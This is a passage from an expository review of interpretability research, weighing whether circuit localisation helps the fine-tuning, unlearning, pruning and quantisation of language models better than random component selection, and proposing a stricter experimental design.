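Each layer adds to the residual stream, so one layer's contribution can outweigh another's. Suppose a model is completing "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the MLP blocks in layers 16 and 18 each add 3 to the logit for "Spain". Layer 6 adds nothing, so tracing identifies layers 16 and 18 as the source of the answer. But if an edit makes layer 6 add 8 to the logit for "Sweden", the model will answer "Sweden", because 8 is more than the total of 6 for "Spain".

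Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Tracing shows where a model carries information about the fact, but a developer needs to know where a change would alter the answer. A successful edit therefore isn't good evidence that the localisation was right.

Tracing was still useful for choosing a token. It identified the last token of the subject, and ROME works better there than at other tokens.

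### Measuring how a circuit changes

Fine-tuning takes many steps, so a circuit that is correct at the start could be out of date before training ends. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), many of whom had also proposed the AND, OR and ADDER gates, tracked this in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained the models on tasks such as arithmetic and Boolean logic, usually while also training them to preserve their answers to OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each circuit component was one weight matrix from an attention head or an MLP block.

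Their first measure, circuit distance, adds up the changes in how much each connection affects the output:

circuit distance = Σ |effect before training − effect after training|

They also rescale the total so they can compare tasks. If three connections have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before training and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 afterwards, the distance before rescaling is 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8.

The second measure, circuit stability, shows how much the circuit depends on the examples used to find it. The researchers draw two random samples, each a fifth of the task's data, and find a circuit from each. Stability is the rank correlation between the connections' effects in the two circuits.

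The table gives results for Mistral after full fine-tuning, with distances in units of 0.00001. The first two tasks are skills, and the last two are sets of factual questions.

| Task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FEVER facts | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
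| zsRE facts | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Attention changed more than the MLP blocks on all four tasks, and both changed less on the factual tasks. But on another task, which involved choosing pronouns, the MLP blocks changed slightly more than attention. Circuits also changed when the researchers trained the model only on examples it already answered correctly.

Some of this distance could be noise. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits. Circuits found on two data samples in the same untrained model would therefore be some distance apart, and measuring that distance would provide a baseline. The noise is probably larger for attention, where circuits are less stable, which could explain part of the difference in the table.

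A large distance also may not mean that the circuit has moved. If training doubled the three effects in the example to 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the distance would be 1.0, more than before, even though the connections would keep the same order of importance. Fine-tuning would have strengthened the existing circuit, and the circuit found before training would be a good guide to which components to train. Chen and colleagues interpret the distances as components moving, but they could distinguish the two possibilities by calculating the rank correlation between the circuits before and after training.

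### Training 800 components

Chen and colleagues then compared three ways of fine-tuning Mistral. One trained every component, another trained the 800 components in a circuit found beforehand, and the third trained 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. By a rough count, 800 is a fifth of the model's matrices.

On arithmetic, training only the circuit clearly beat training the whole network, but it had no substantial advantage over training random components. Restricted training also beat full training on the four other tasks tested. The gain therefore apparently came from restricting the training rather than from finding the circuit. The researchers suggest that having fewer weights to adjust makes it easier to learn one task while preserving another.

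A proposed explanation for why the circuit fails to help is that it leaves out components the task will need later in training. Freezing these components prevents the model from using them.

To test this, they varied the size of the circuit from 500 to 4,000 components. They report the best results at 3,000 to 3,500, which is nearly 80% of the total, so the restriction was small. This is weak evidence, because arithmetic accuracy was between 71% and 76% at every size, for both circuits and random selections. Accuracy on OpenBookQA was between 24% and 27%, about what guessing among four options would give, so the test could hardly show whether training preserved the ability to answer these questions.

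Another experiment supports their explanation better. They fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the fine-tuned version, then trained only those components in the original model. On arithmetic, this gave higher accuracy on both the target task and the preserved one than training the circuit found before fine-tuning. They show these results only in plots.

This procedure has no practical use for a developer as it stands, because it requires the full training first. A short trial run might be enough to show which components the training will use. Gradients at the start of training might also help, since they show which weights the first steps will change. Circuits found by edge attribution patching, which uses gradients, moved less during arithmetic training than those found with a learned mask (1.27 versus 1.55). Arithmetic accuracy was about the same for both, at 73% and 74%, but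 on pronouns the gradient method scored 91% and the learned mask 84%.

One inconsistency makes the arithmetic results harder to trust. In the three-way comparison, Chen and colleagues say that accuracy never exceeded its level before training. Elsewhere, they report that full fine-tuning of the same model on arithmetic raised accuracy by 33 percentage points.

Even without a mask, full fine-tuning may concentrate its changes in a subset of the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning doesn't update all of a model's weights even when all of them are trainable. A mask might therefore make little difference if it includes the weights that training would have changed anyway, and it could do harm if it leaves them out.

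### Forgetting facts and forgetting a skill

Studies of unlearning (training a model to lose some knowledge or ability) often report that localisation beats random selection. Chen and colleagues think this is because those studies mostly remove facts, which depend more on MLP blocks, whose circuits move less during training.

They tested this by making a model unlearn the biology in a dataset called WMDP-Bio and, separately, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. A model with this skill continues "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The forgetting score is the percentage of answers the model gets wrong on the unlearned task, so higher is better.

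| Unlearned task | Components trained | Forgetting score | Accuracy on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Biology | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Biology | Circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated patterns | All | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Repeated patterns | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Repeated patterns | Circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% |

On biology, the circuit's forgetting score was 2.0 points higher than the random selection's, compared with 0.3 on repeated patterns. This fits the explanation, but the gaps are small. The researchers ran five random seeds and say the results varied little, but they report a representative run, so it's hard to tell whether a two-point gap is reliable.

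They call the success of localisation in unlearning studies an "illusion of effectiveness". That seems too strong, because if circuits for facts stay in place during training, localisation can help a developer remove facts, even if it doesn't help with skills.

### Circuit masks and random masks

Seth and colleagues made a similar comparison with their CircuitKIT library. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 500 questions from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Using the same data and settings each time, they trained the top 30% of components in a circuit ranking, a random 30%, or the whole model.

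They tested accuracy on 300 other questions and used the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text to measure damage to its general language ability. A perplexity of 11 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. The original model had a perplexity of 11.05 and answered 41.3% of the questions correctly.

Each table cell gives the accuracy and then the perplexity. The Taylor method uses gradients to estimate how much removing each component would increase the model's loss, and is not a circuit method.

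| Ranking method | Top 30% | Random 30% | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7%, 12.1 | 66.7%, 11.7 | 67.7%, 14.2 |
| Integrated-gradients patching | 67.0%, 12.0 | 66.3%, 13.9 | 66.3%, 20.6 |
| Edge attribution patching | 65.3%, 14.1 | 65.7%, 13.8 | 68.3%, 22.0 |
| Taylor | 69.0%, 11.6 | 66.3%, 13.9 | 66.3%, 20.6 |

The largest gain of a ranked mask over a random one was 3.0 percentage points, or nine questions. Across 16 combinations of ranking method and model, ranked masks scored an average of 0.1 points lower than random ones. Both kinds of mask kept perplexity fairly close to its original value, while training the whole model raised it to between 14.2 and 22.0. Seth and colleagues conclude that freezing any 70% of the model protects its language ability.

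The experiments used only one random seed and the same learning rate throughout. Training the whole model changes more weights at each step, and this alone may explain why it caused more damage. A lower learning rate or fewer steps might have protected the model without a mask.

This task may also be a poor test of localisation. An accuracy of 41.3% on yes/no questions is worse than guessing, and the same model scored 75.5% on BoolQ in another of their studies, with a different test procedure. Much of the improvement could therefore come from learning the expected answer format, which a model can probably learn through many different components.

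### Choosing components to delete or compress

Selection mattered much more when Seth and colleagues used the rankings for pruning, or deleting components to make a model smaller. They set the lowest-ranked 30% of the same model's attention heads and MLP blocks to zero and measured how much of its BoolQ accuracy remained.

| Ranking method | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Taylor | 102.7% |
| IBCircuit | 98.6% |
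| EAP-GP | 92.7% |
| Edge attribution patching | 86.6% |
| Integrated-gradients patching | 57.1% |
| Random | 51.9% |
| CD-T | 50.2% |

A good ranking of what to delete preserved nearly all the accuracy, while a random one lost about half. But circuits with higher faithfulness scores, as measured by patching, tended to produce rankings that preserved less accuracy. Across ten methods, the rank correlation between the patching score and the accuracy retained was −0.78.

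Seth and colleagues also tried quantisation, which saves memory by storing weights less precisely. They stored most weights with 3 bits each and used the rankings to decide which components should keep higher precision. Here, the patching score didn't reliably predict how much accuracy the model retained (a correlation of 0.23), but the zero-ablation score did (0.73). They suggest that setting activations to zero is closer than patching to the damage quantisation does.

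These intervention studies come from a wider audit by the same researchers, listed as under review, that covers ten ranking methods, two models and two tasks. The researchers report in their summary that the relationship between patching faithfulness and pruning changes sign from one task to another. The correlation of −0.78 therefore isn't a general rule, but it is a good reason to test an intervention directly instead of trusting the circuit's score.

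### Finding where the model looks up a fact

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) provides better evidence that choosing the right components can help. It compares two ways of localising facts. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing and attribution patching, ranks components by their effect on the final answer. Fact-lookup localisation identifies MLP layers that add information about the subject to the residual stream before later components use it to answer.

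For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations. They selected the layers where accuracy rose sharply, because the model seems to retrieve the sport there. For more varied facts, they first used path patching to find the components that directly affect the answer's logits, then looked for the MLP blocks with the largest effect through those components.

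They fine-tuned the selected components in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to replace some of the facts. The training also penalised changes to other facts and to ordinary text. Their controls included random components, random MLP components, all the MLP components, and the whole model. The selections from the two kinds of localisation and the random selection contained the same number of weights.

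Their tests were more demanding than repeating the original question. They asked multiple-choice questions about the edited facts, and they retrained the edited model on half the old facts to see whether the other half came back. Edits to the fact-lookup layers held up best overall and had fewer side effects. Output tracing often did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' result.

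This makes sense if a model retrieves a fact in one place and turns it into an answer in another. For example, a developer might train the later components to write "golf" when the prompt asks about a basketball player. The information about basketball is still in the activations at the player's name, and the model may use it through another route when answering a multiple-choice question. Changing the components that look up the fact removes the information that both routes use.

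The method needs considerable human analysis. Factual recall is one of the best-studied abilities of language models, but a developer who wants to correct a reasoning error may not know which stage is equivalent to the lookup stage.

### Reconciling the results

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they test for different things. A model can learn to give a new answer through many components, so Hase and colleagues found edits that worked far from where tracing located the fact. Removing the old answer is harder, because the model can still produce it through any route left intact. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Seth and colleagues report testing whether the unlearned material returns when their fine-tuned models are retrained on it or asked about it in a different format. Such tests might reveal a difference between circuit masks and random ones even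 where the ordinary scores are the same.

The kind of ability probably matters too. Guo and colleagues edited facts through MLP layers, where Chen and colleagues found the least change and the larger advantage for a circuit. Reading comprehension and arithmetic depend on moving and combining information between tokens, so they may rely more on attention heads, whose circuits seem to change more.

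Another difference is how many weights the repair can change. A random 30% of a large model contains hundreds of millions of weights, and gradient training can probably find a solution among them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that a model can have several very different circuits for the same task, each faithful, sparse and complete. This may help, because a large random selection would then be likely to include useful parts of at least one.

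Deleting components gives the model no chance to adapt, so a bad choice does more damage. Selection also made a large difference when Sun and colleagues repaired backdoors by searching for new weights without gradients.

The choice of control can also change the conclusion. If a method selects mostly middle-layer MLP blocks, those blocks may outperform random components from the whole model only because training works well in those layers. Guo and colleagues partly addressed this by including random MLP components as a control. A stricter control would also draw them from the same layers as the selected components.

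### A convincing comparison

A study that wants to show that localisation makes a repair work should start with one repair set and fine-tune copies of the same model on it, changing only which components it trains:

- the whole model
- the circuit found before training
- at least 20 random selections with the same number of weights, matched to the circuit by layer and component type
- the components with the largest gradients on the repair set
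- the circuit found after a trial run of full fine-tuning

The gradient selection takes little compute, so a circuit should outperform it to justify the extra work. The last version shows how much a developer could gain from knowing in advance which components the training will use.

The researchers should choose the learning rate and number of steps separately for each version, using validation data. Otherwise, a setting that happens to suit the circuit version could make the others look worse. They should also repeat the training with several random seeds, and find the circuit again from new samples of the failures.

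Besides the usual checks on new failures, similar inputs and general abilities, researchers should test the repaired model on the same problems in a different format. If the repair is meant to remove something, they should also retrain the model on part of what it lost and see whether the rest returns.

The versions are best compared at the same level of damage. One version might correct 70% of the failures while raising perplexity from 11 to 15, and another might correct 65% while leaving it at 11. Stopping the first one earlier could show that they don't really differ.

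Running many random selections shows how much their results vary. If they correct between 52% and 64% of new failures and the circuit corrects 63%, a random selection can do as well as the circuit. If the circuit corrects 75%, finding it probably helped. The researchers should repeat the comparison with 1%, 5% and 30% of the weights, because localisation should matter most when the repair can change very few weights. If the circuit does better only at 1%, finding it would still be useful to a developer who needs a very small edit, but anyone free to train 30% of the model could skip the search.
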